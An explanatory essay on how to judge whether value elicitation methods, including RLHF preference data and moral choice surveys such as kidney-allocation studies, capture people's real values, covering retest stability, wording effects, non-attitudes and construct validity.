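# How to tell whether a value elicitation method has captured people's real values

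## What it would mean to capture a person's values

Value elicitation is the practice of finding out what people value by asking them, watching what they choose or reading what they write. Political scientists have questioned voters about policy since at least the 1950s, and economists have long used surveys to estimate the monetary value of clean air and wetlands. Developers of AI systems now elicit values too, because they want a system to act in line with the values of the people it affects. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Other projects survey people, interview them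 with a chatbot, or infer their values from chat logs. All of these methods produce a record of what somebody values, but nobody can check that record against a known true answer.

A single case shows the difficulty. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient in each pair should receive the one available kidney. In one pair, Patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, could work 10 hours a week after the transplant and is of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight. Suppose a participant clicks on Patient A.

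The participant may care most about the years of life that a transplant adds, or about the people who depend on the patient. She may count Patient B's weight against him. In interviews about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants put urgent cases first, some favoured patients whose recovery would help the most other people, and some considered whether the patient would take care of the new organ. Others counted past irresponsibility against patients. The participant may also have found the two patients evenly matched and clicked only because the screen required a choice. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studied cases in which people cannot decide, whereas earlier studies of such choices had covered only strict preferences, in which a person ranks one patient above the other.

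### Preferences, values and measurement

The click on Patient A expresses a preference, which is a ranking of one option over another on a particular occasion. A value is a lasting standard that a person uses to judge options, such as the conviction that a scarce organ should go where it adds the most life. Different values can lead to the same preference, as the interviews show, and a person applying the same value can reverse their preference when the facts about the patients change. A method that collects only preferences therefore doesn't establish which values led to them.

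Definitions of values vary in the AI literature. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining them as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Its example is a person looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. She wants a place that is open and that allows the intimacy she values in friendship. Both are criteria, but only intimacy counts as a value, because the restaurant being open matters to her only as a means of getting dinner.

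An elicitation method is any procedure that turns a person's answers, choices or conversation into a record of what they value. It is a kind of measuring instrument, and psychologists judge instruments on their reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is how well it measures what its makers say it measures.

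A method can have the first property without the second. A participant who always clicks the patient on the left will give perfectly repeatable answers while the layout stays the same, but they will carry no information about her views on kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues randomly swapped the patients' positions, partly to stop participants from noticing repeats, and the swap also exposes this habit. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. Raters often have to say which of a chatbot's answers is more helpful. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may be consistent and sincere, but a developer who pools their ratings has mixed measurements of two different things.

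It is harder to capture a person's values when their answers change for no relevant reason. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who says one day that a health district should spread its resources equally over all hospitals, and the next day that it should treat as many patients as possible, though nothing relevant has changed. Someone who recorded only the first answer would have no good reason to trust it, even if the answer was clear.

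### Validating a measure without an answer key

Some tests are easy to validate because we can observe what they are meant to predict. An employer might have applicants manipulate blocks to find out who will do the job well. After a few months, he can compare the scores with job performance. Psychologists call an outside standard like job performance a criterion.

We have no infallible measure of a person's values to check an elicitation method against. What people do depends on money, habit and fear as well as on what they value. A long interview is another elicitation method with its own errors, and so is asking a friend. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the same problem with personality tests. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether a certain way of responding to drawings reveals "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's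 ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously better evidence of rigidity than the drawing test, so the researcher can't assume that the psychiatrist is right whenever the two measures disagree.

Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to test predictions about the scores. They use the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that a researcher supposes people have but nobody observes directly. The researcher first writes down what the construct is and how it should relate to other things, some of them observable. Cronbach and Meehl call this web of expected relations a nomological network. The researcher uses it to predict what the test scores should and should not correlate with, then collects data to check those predictions.

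"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an example in which scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and that patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other groups. The correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which is evidence against ambition. No single result is decisive, but together they support the anxiety interpretation because it accounts for all of them and the ambition interpretation does not.

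People can come to trust a measure more than the evidence that first supported it. They first found that a column of mercury rose and fell roughly in step with how hot things felt. The mercury proved more consistent than the feeling, since observers agreed on its readings and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point on the scale. Physicists eventually explained why. Today, if an object feels hotter or colder than the thermometer indicates, people trust the thermometer. They could in principle come to trust a value elicitation method over a person's offhand description of herself, but only after a comparable run of successes.

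To apply this procedure to the kidney survey, a tester might first propose that the answers measure how much weight a participant gives to years of life gained. If so, the participant should favour the same patient when asked again next week. She should show a similar weight when she rates patients one at a time, and her past answers should predict her choices between patients she has not yet seen. Her answers should not depend on which patient appears on the left. Each success makes the proposal more credible, but Cronbach and Meehl hold that researchers adopt a construct and never prove it correct. They want testers to state a degree of validity rather than announce that a test "is valid".

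Failures are harder to interpret, because disagreement between two tests of the same construct doesn't by itself show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. With values, the idea of the construct could really be at fault, because the person may have had no settled standard for either test to measure.

### Values that people retrieve and values that they construct

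Much elicitation rests on the belief that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, and that careful questions reveal these opinions without changing them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), call this belief an article of faith and ask what happens when people do not know what they want. A question may then confuse them, which adds random error, or hint at the correct reply, which pushes answers in one direction. It may also lead people to express firmer and more coherent opinions than they have.

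In *The Construction of Preference*, a review of two decades of experiments, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) argues that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar decisions form their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than reading them off a "master list". Preferences formed this way are called constructed preferences. In one of the experiments he reviews, participants compared an improvement in air quality with a computer upgrade. They tended to prefer the cleaner air when choosing between the two, but to put a higher price on the computer upgrade when stating what each was worth to them. About 41% of them reversed their preference in this way. This is probably because people look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for clean air are nobler, whereas when they set a price they think of what computers cost in shops.

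If these people had a ranking in their heads, at least one of the two questions failed to measure it correctly. Slovic concludes that there was often no ranking. He and two colleagues had already urged the designers of such surveys to work like architects, helping people build a defensible statement of their values, rather than like archaeologists uncovering what is already there.

There is strong evidence that people construct their answers when asked, but it concerns preferences more than values, and most of it comes from options that people rarely have to compare. Someone may come to the kidney survey with a firm, long-held belief that added years of life matter, but no view on how many years in the queue should offset five years of life. She would have to work out that trade-off during the survey, while drawing on a belief she already had. It seems more likely that people do both than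 that they only recall their values or only construct them, so the same survey can record a person's values well in some answers and create them in others.

Sometimes people answer a question on which they have no opinion, and such an answer is called a non-attitude. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who had data from interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) reports that on a typical policy question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Answers were least stable on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He thought that voters without an ideology had probably never considered this question before and would not consider it again until the next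 interview.

*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate, explains why Converse did not think voters had changed their minds. Overall opinion hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should add up over time. Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and the rest answered at random, out of politeness or to hide their ignorance. This model fitted the figures for the housing and power question almost perfectly.

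Critics John Pierce and Douglas Rose, and separately Christopher Achen, argued from the same interviews that the voters had stable attitudes and that imprecise questions recorded them badly. Smith accepts that poor questions cause some of the instability in people's answers but doubts that they cause all of it. Surveys seem to suppress admissions of ignorance. When an interviewer explicitly offers "don't know", the share of people who choose it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. Smith also finds Converse's line between attitude and non-attitude too sharp. Converse's descriptions of non-attitudes seem to include even someone who understands the question, has never thought about it before, and gives a sincere opinion on the spot. It is unclear whether they also cover someone who has some feeling about the issue but only weak or confused thoughts.

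A person who forms a sincere opinion on the spot has what Slovic would call a constructed preference. The difference between this and having no opinion matters to anyone who uses the data, but the two can look much alike in a table of inconsistent responses. Someone who picks Patient A under three wordings out of four is probably weighing real considerations that the wording makes more or less vivid, and Ghafouri and colleagues would let a developer treat her as having a weak preference for A. If a person has no preference, collecting more answers from them won't help the developer find one.

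### Three things a record can claim to show

Whether a method works depends on what its makers claim it records. They may claim that it records what people now judge to be right, what people tend to choose, or what people would accept on reflection, with more information and time to think. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* get the kidney, not whom they would give it to, so their data bear most directly on judgment. A participant could sincerely judge that Patient A should get the kidney but, when facing both families, give it to the patient who had waited longer.

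Testing a claim about a person's present judgment requires asking the same question again after a short interval, and also asking it in different words. Testing a claim about choice requires observing choices, preferably ones with something at stake. Questionnaire answers are not a substitute, however consistent they are. A claim about reflection is the most demanding to test, because the person has to see the record of what she said, consider points she had overlooked, and have the chance to reject her earlier answers. Even then she may not reach a single answer. Slovic allows that quite different justifications for a decision could be equally legitimate, so long as people have thought them through.

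The same result can count for one claim and against another. Suppose the participant reads about life on dialysis and switches to Patient B, who has waited longer. Her first answer may have accurately recorded what she judged at the time, but it was wrong about what she would accept on reflection. A tester who hasn't said which of these claims is being tested can interpret almost any result as a success. Cronbach and Meehl argued that whether a stable score on retesting counts for or against a test depends on the theory of what the test measures. They also insisted that testers publish that theory. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it fails.

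Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the usual RLHF procedure takes for granted that each rater has a preference between the two outputs, that the task captures it, and that pooling the ratings cancels out the errors. These assumptions are roughly right when a rater compares a factual answer with a garbled one. But when the outputs are two replies to a question about abortion, the rater's choice could reflect a considered judgment, a taste in prose, or no real opinion at all, and the reward model learns from it in the same way.

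Researchers can test such claims against five criteria. Test-retest stability is how closely a person's answers to the same question agree on different occasions. Agreement across methods is how closely a person's results match across different wordings, formats or instruments. Prediction of later choices is how well a record of someone's values forecasts judgments or behaviour that weren't used to build it. Endorsement is a person's acceptance of the record as their own after seeing it. A legitimacy rating is a participant's judgment that the process or its outcome was fair and acceptable.

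The criteria of stability, robustness to wording and prediction of behaviour come from survey research, and Ghafouri and colleagues list them among the marks of a genuine preference. Endorsement and legitimacy reflect a further demand. In Klingefjord and colleagues' version, the people an AI model affects should recognise and endorse the values its developers train it on. This demand concerns who has the authority to say what a person values, and a record of someone's values could meet every statistical standard without satisfying it.

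## Asking the same people again

The simplest way to test an elicitation method is to ask the same people the same questions again. Psychologists routinely report how consistent people's answers are across two occasions, but Boerstler and colleagues note that surveys of moral preferences for AI almost always ask each question only once.

### Designing a retest

The interval between the two occasions should be long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that they are unlikely to change their minds. Twenty minutes is too short. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) repeated an early question about 20 minutes later, after an average of 127 other questions, and asked participants to reproduce their first answer, which 60% did. Some of them would have given the same answer without remembering it, because they still held the same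 opinion or guessed correctly. By comparing people who said they remembered their answer with those who said they didn't, the researchers estimated that 17% reproduced it because of memory.

Nobody has established how much longer a tester should wait. In 1990 van Meurs and Saris found that about 70% of Dutch panel members could repeat an answer after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, suggest from this that two weeks may be too short, and they found that some members of a German panel still remembered their answers after four months. But Marx and colleagues repeated health questionnaires after either two days or two weeks and found no significant difference in reliability. People may remember an answer without letting it influence the next one. Rettig, Höhne and Blom (2022), in *Memory Effects*, also found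 that people recall extreme answers better than moderate ones, so a short interval could make strong opinions look more stable than they are.

Testers can also disguise the repeats. Boerstler and colleagues showed participants 60 pairs of patients per session, most of them random combinations that appeared only once, so a repeated pair looked much like the rest. They also swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others, and changed the characters' names between sessions. But someone who gives most weight to whichever feature she reads first may change her answer when the order changes, so a shuffled retest measures sensitivity to layout along with stability over time. Testers can separate the two by keeping the layout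 fixed for some of the repeats.

Repeating a question both within and between sessions also helps to separate the causes of contradictory answers. A participant's mood and circumstances usually change little within 20 minutes, and she has little chance to learn anything new. If she contradicts herself as often within a session as between sessions, the tester has no reason to think her views change from day to day. However, she can remember her earlier answers more easily within a session, so she may look more consistent than she is. The larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies used both kinds of repeat, as did a bigger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). Both papers pool the two kinds in their main results.

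Each repeated item takes up time that participants could spend on a new one. The two teams repeated six pairs and filled most of each session with new pairs, which let them estimate how much weight participants gave to each feature. Six pairs are enough to estimate the average stability of a group, but scores for one person on one pair are unreliable. Someone who departs from her usual answer 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of giving it ten times in a row, and would then look perfectly stable.

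The repeated items should include both easy and hard ones. Easy items show whether people are paying attention, but a retest with only easy items would produce high scores without testing difficult trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues tried 17 candidate pairs of patients on 67 people before choosing six. In the two easiest pairs, one patient had the advantage on seven features and the other on one. In two more pairs, each patient had the advantage on two features and the other four were equal. In the last two, each patient had the advantage on four features. The researchers also included two attention checks per session, in which one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. They discarded any session in which a participant chose that patient.

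### Scoring the answers

Both kidney studies score a repeated pair by how often a participant gives her usual answer. If she sees the pair ten times and chooses Patient A eight times, her response stability for that pair is 80%. The score cannot fall below 50%, because her usual answer is whichever one she gave at least half the time. Keswani and colleagues define response stability in words as the share of answers that differ from the usual one, but their formula and results use the share that match it.

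A participant who tosses a coin for every answer will usually score above 50%. If she sees a pair twice, she has an even chance of giving the same answer both times and scoring 100%. Otherwise she scores 50%, so her average is 75%. If she sees the pair ten times, her average is 62%. A score of 75% is no better than chance if the pair was shown twice, but clearly better if it was shown ten times. This matters when comparing participants who attended different numbers of sessions. In Keswani and colleagues' study, a coin-tosser who attended three sessions would have seen each pair six times and averaged 66%, while one who attended all five would have averaged 62%.

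Another measure is the share of people who change their answer between two occasions. It gives a higher figure for the same inconsistency. Suppose everyone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question, and each answer independently has a 10% chance of departing from it. Two answers disagree when exactly one of them departs, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. So 18% of people could change their answers even if nobody has changed their mind.

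Agreement also tends to be high when most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement a tester observes with the agreement that two unrelated sets of answers would show by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose people's first and second answers agree 85% of the time. If the answers split evenly between the two patients, unrelated answers would agree half of the time, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If 90% of the answers on each occasion favour Patient A, unrelated answers would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17. This low kappa means that the retest provides little evidence that the question can distinguish people who favour Patient B from people who chose B by mistake. It doesn't mean that people answered carelessly. When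 nearly everyone favours the same patient, a tester should report the raw agreement and the split of answers alongside kappa.

When people answer on a rating scale, testers usually report the correlation between the first and second ratings. Psychometricians often consider 0.70 adequate, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this is only a convention. A correlation doesn't reflect a change that everybody shares. If every participant's second rating were one point higher than their first, the correlation would be perfect.

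### Retests of kidney choices

Boerstler and colleagues were the first to retest the moral choices that AI researchers usually ask about, in which people compare two possible recipients of a benefit or harm. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to up to ten sessions over two weeks. Many dropped out, so the results cover those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the smaller study and 52 in the larger.

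On easy pairs, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs in the larger study, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. They were least consistent when choosing between a patient who would gain 25 years of life and one who would gain 20 but had waited longer. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time.

The researchers found little sign that people changed their answers out of carelessness. Stability was no higher when they looked only at slower answers, and on the hard pairs people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). Misclicks were probably rare too, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time on any repeated pair. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the results either.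 The patients in one easy pair differed on all five features, just like those in the hard pairs, and participants were 99% stable on it.

Close calls were a better explanation. From each participant's answers, Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight she gave each feature, then added up the weighted features to get a priority score for each patient. On the hard pairs, participants' choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer together (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). Someone who considers two patients almost equally deserving may choose either one on a given day without changing her standards. But close calls are also the most informative about how she trades one feature off against another, so a developer could make a survey more stable by removing the hard pairs but would learn much less from it.

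Keswani and colleagues ran a similar study with many more people. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers only the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each patient now had eight features, including past violent crimes, drinking before diagnosis and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average. Their answers were less stable on pairs that were close calls by their own weights, and when they took more features into account. These results fit the earlier ones, though people who return for three sessions may well be more conscientious than people who do not.

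Response stability covers only the repeated pairs. To find out whether participants changed how they decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. The model estimates how much each feature influenced that person's choices. They then used the person's models from two sessions to predict choices on the same 10,000 random pairs. They call the rate at which the predictions agreed, with a correction for chance like the one in kappa, model stability. A participant who wavers on close calls but gives the features much the same weights every time would have low response stability and high model stability.

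Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly (rank correlation −0.12). If participants had fixed weights and only made random slips, sessions a week apart should agree as well as sessions two days apart. The decline suggests that some participants gradually changed how they chose, but it doesn't show why.

The level of model stability is harder to interpret than its decline, because 60 answers are too few to determine a person's weights exactly. To measure this problem, Boerstler and colleagues invented a participant who follows a fixed rule without error, first comparing waiting times, then dependents, and so on. Models of this imaginary participant's sessions agreed only about 88% of the time. Models of a real participant's sessions agreed 80% to 81% of the time, and models of two different people 73% to 75%. Fitting the models could therefore account for more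 than half of the apparent disagreement between a person's sessions. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide, but people who kept the same weights and sometimes made errors would also fall short of 88%.

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Group | People | Response stability | Model stability | How they decided over the sessions |
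|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 147 | Higher | Higher | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| C2 | 49 | Higher | Lower | Started with more features than C1, then narrowed in the same way |
| C3 | 55 | Lower | Higher | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| C4 | 153 | Lower | Lower | Used the most features and changed their weights considerably |

Most people were above the median on both measures or below it on both. This is partly because people who answer the repeated pairs erratically usually answer the others erratically too, which makes their fitted models differ. Splitting at the median also labels about half of any sample unstable, however consistent its members are. The model stability groups may have a further problem. Each person's score is a sum over consecutive sessions, so people who attended only three sessions have fewer terms in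 their sum, and the paper describes no adjustment for this.

The groups differed in how well AI models could predict their choices. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's own answers and tested them on answers held back from training. For one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in C4 than in C1. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers showed a gap of 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Some of this gap is inevitable, because no model can reliably predict random answers. But the errors for C4 also increased with the number of questions since training, and this increase was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Random answers would be equally hard to predict however many questions had passed, so the increase is further evidence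 of drift.

### Why answers change

The narrowing in groups C1 and C2 has at least two plausible explanations. People may have grown tired of comparing eight features and started looking only at the one or two they cared about most. Or they may have learned what mattered to them by making dozens of choices, and stopped considering the features that didn't. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should favor the early answers if people were tired, because they were still considering all of the information then, but the later answers if people were learning.

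The inconsistency in groups C3 and C4 is just as ambiguous. These participants may not have formed a settled view, in which case the developer should keep asking. Or they may prefer to judge each case afresh because a life depends on it. If so, the researchers suggest that an AI system could follow their current preferences while pointing out the inconsistency. C4 also answered faster than C3, which could be a sign of less careful thought.

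Choices alone cannot settle these questions, because different causes can produce the same choices. Suppose two participants both choose Patient A in the first three sessions and Patient B in the last two. One has been reading about dialysis and now gives more weight to waiting time. The other has stopped reading past the first line. Their records are identical, and recording more choices might not distinguish them, since a shortcut can last as long as a new conviction. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

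Asking people at least three times helps distinguish temporary changes from lasting ones. If changes last, a person's third answer should resemble her second more than her first. If they are temporary departures from a fixed view, the first answer should predict the third as well as the second does. Converse reasoned similarly about voters. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to 183 questions from a large American survey that interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart. They analysed three groups of respondents, which gave 536 sets of answers. A model with fixed views and temporary departures fitted better in 71% of these, a model with lasting changes fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

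Vaisey and Kiley conclude that when someone changes her answer to a survey question, we should assume by default that the change is temporary. This assumption is reasonable for familiar political and social questions, on which most adults have had years to form a view. It is less convincing for kidney allocation, which most participants had probably never considered before the survey, so they had more to learn. A change can also last without being carefully considered, because someone who discovers a quick way through the survey may use it in every later session.

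Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked more directly for changes that people had reasons for. They asked 288 people about six dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a footbridge to save five, and asked again six to eight days later. Participants rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On a typical dilemma, 14% of participants moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, and this figure ranged from 8% to 20% across the six. More than half of the participants switched sides at least once, so the changes didn't come from just a few erratic people.

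They then invited everyone back for a third session, which 241 people completed successfully. The odds of switching sides between the second and third sessions were about five times as high for people who had switched between the first and second. Switching twice returned them to their original side, whereas people who had switched for good reasons should mostly have kept their new opinion. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and this group made about 19% of the switches between the first two sessions. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were no more likely to switch.

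All of this evidence suggests that reflection explains only a minority of the changes. It isn't decisive, because people often can't say accurately why their judgments changed, and some may have forgotten a reason that moved them. The instability doesn't seem to be limited to far-fetched dilemmas. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared such dilemmas with general moral statements from two standard questionnaires and found similar stability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some psychologists classify people as utilitarian or not by a single dilemma. About one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

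In the interviews about kidney allocation, reflection did change some answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* asked 20 people to explain which features should matter and then to choose between patients in two of the hard pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study. Four of the 20 changed their view of whether a feature was relevant while they were explaining it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but began to see those hours as a sign of future quality of life when comparing two patients. Two others changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

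Such a person would look inconsistent in data that recorded only their choices, although their later answer might be better considered than the first. The interviews also revealed causes of instability other than a change of values. Some participants wanted more information about the patients and said that it could change their decision. Without it, they may assume one thing today and another next week. Another participant gave more weight to waiting time in one pair than in the other, because the two patients were closer on everything else. A person can follow a rule like this consistently, but anyone who fits a model with fixed weights may mistake it for a change of mind.

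Interviewing people about their reasons can change what they think. If Slovic is right that people often construct preferences while answering, some of these four may have formed a new opinion during the interview rather than discovered an existing one. Four people out of 20 are also too few to estimate how common such changes are. A tester could learn more by combining the two methods. After an ordinary retest, an interviewer could show participants two of their conflicting answers and ask whether one was a mistake, whether they had changed their mind, or whether the patients seemed equally deserving. To check for fatigue, the tester could give a random half of the participants much shorter sessions and see whether they keep using more features.

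### Why stable answers can still be wrong

If people change their answers when asked again, that is a clear warning that the method has not captured their real values. Stable answers are weaker evidence that it has, because people can repeat errors too. Suppose a participant misunderstands "years on the transplant waiting list" as the number of years a patient can still safely wait. She will favour the patient with the lower number every time, which is the opposite of what she intends. Another participant could be just as consistent because of a prejudice against obese patients that she would disown if she noticed it.

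Statistical corrections don't solve this problem. Vaisey and Kiley's model includes a term for each person's constant tendency to answer a question in a particular way. They acknowledge that this term combines the person's settled view with any bias in how the question measures it. More sessions would make the estimate of this combination more precise but would not separate the two.

Shortcuts can also produce more stable answers than careful thought. A participant who gives every kidney to the patient with more dependents, and looks at nothing else unless they are tied, will score close to 100%. Another who tries to balance eight features will sometimes contradict herself on close calls. Keswani and colleagues' most stable group relied on fewer features than the least stable, and the stable groups' choices matched their own ratings of how much each feature mattered less well. Their answers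 were not necessarily careless, since some people sincerely believe that one consideration should decide. But a developer who kept only the most consistent participants could favour people with simple rules over people with complicated values. For the same reason, a computer simulation of a participant could be more consistent than she is and still misrepresent her.

How much stability is enough depends partly on how the developer will use the answers. Boerstler and colleagues consider 80% to 90% stability adequate for some purposes, but want researchers to repeat difficult questions when the decision is as serious as who gets a kidney. Even 100% stability would not reveal a participant who misreads the waiting list, because she would keep giving the same wrong answer until somebody described the patients to her in different words.

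## Comparing answers across wordings and methods

Suppose the kidney survey replaced "years on the transplant waiting list: 7" with "has already waited seven years for a kidney". The participant who misread the original line would notice her mistake and start choosing different patients, while someone who had understood it would answer as before. Rewording a question is the smallest change a tester can make. Asking for ratings or prices instead of choices is a larger change, and using a different instrument, such as an interview instead of a survey, is larger still.

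Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place these comparisons on a continuum from reliability to validity. They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Two wordings of a survey question can easily share a flaw, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either works. Agreement between a survey and an interview is stronger evidence because they share fewer flaws.

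### Rewording the question

A reworded question has to mean the same thing as the original. Ghafouri and colleagues accept replacing "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?" but reject replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete", which adds a second criterion. They also treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, although an insult can be harmful without being dangerous.

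The tester also needs to repeat some questions word for word, because people contradict themselves even when the wording stays the same. If participants give the same answer to an identical question 85% of the time and to a reworded one 75% of the time, only the 10-point difference is due to the wording.

The cheapest design gives each wording to a different group and compares the average answers. This shows whether a wording shifts answers in one direction, but it misses changes that cancel out, such as when half the participants become stricter and half become more lenient. Detecting those changes requires the same people to answer both versions, preferably some days apart.

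A tester can also replace whole sets of questions. Values questionnaires usually have several items for each value, so the tester can split one into shorter forms and use a different form each time, which prevents people from repeating answers they remember. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gave 100 people a 57-item questionnaire and compared three blocks of its items on four broad dimensions of value. Each block's scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with the full questionnaire's, but these figures are inflated because every block is part of the questionnaire. When the researchers treated a single block as a substitute for the others, agreement was 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

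### Inconsistent ratings in AI feedback data

Few datasets of human feedback allow such comparisons, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that do. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and *PluriHarms* (2026) contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful prompts are. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and called two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

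These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same reply, and a person can reasonably give different scores to different replies. In PluriHarms, more than 100 of the 240 differences were in the direction the researchers expected, because one prompt in the pair was worse than the other. According to the paper, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. The 56% figure probably comes from a larger set of 43,933 pairs in an appendix, 55% of which were inconsistent.

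The researchers then narrowed the PRISM data to 44 cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to the same reply, by the same model, to the same prompt. The scores were 15 to 90 points apart. They read each case and sorted it into one of four types.

| Type of response | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion to report | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
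| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment from whatever comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater has a real view that is still forming | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

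The percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among raters, because the researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistent scores and left out everyone who scored a repeated reply the same way. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called a response a non-attitude mainly when they could not imagine a reasonable preference about the content, so they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category. They treat the link between content and type as support for their scheme, but they assigned the types partly by content. Still, a developer learns almost nothing about a rater's values when she scores the same greeting 10 and 100, whatever the cause.

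The wording test used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged to be equivalent. Both prompts in one pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but one mentioned "boron control systems" and the other "boron levels". One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. Across the three pairs, 70.8% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. The share more than 30 points apart was 24% for the reactor prompts and 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, but only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

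The researchers also used four pairs of prompts in which they thought one was clearly worse. In 7.9% of these comparisons, a rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

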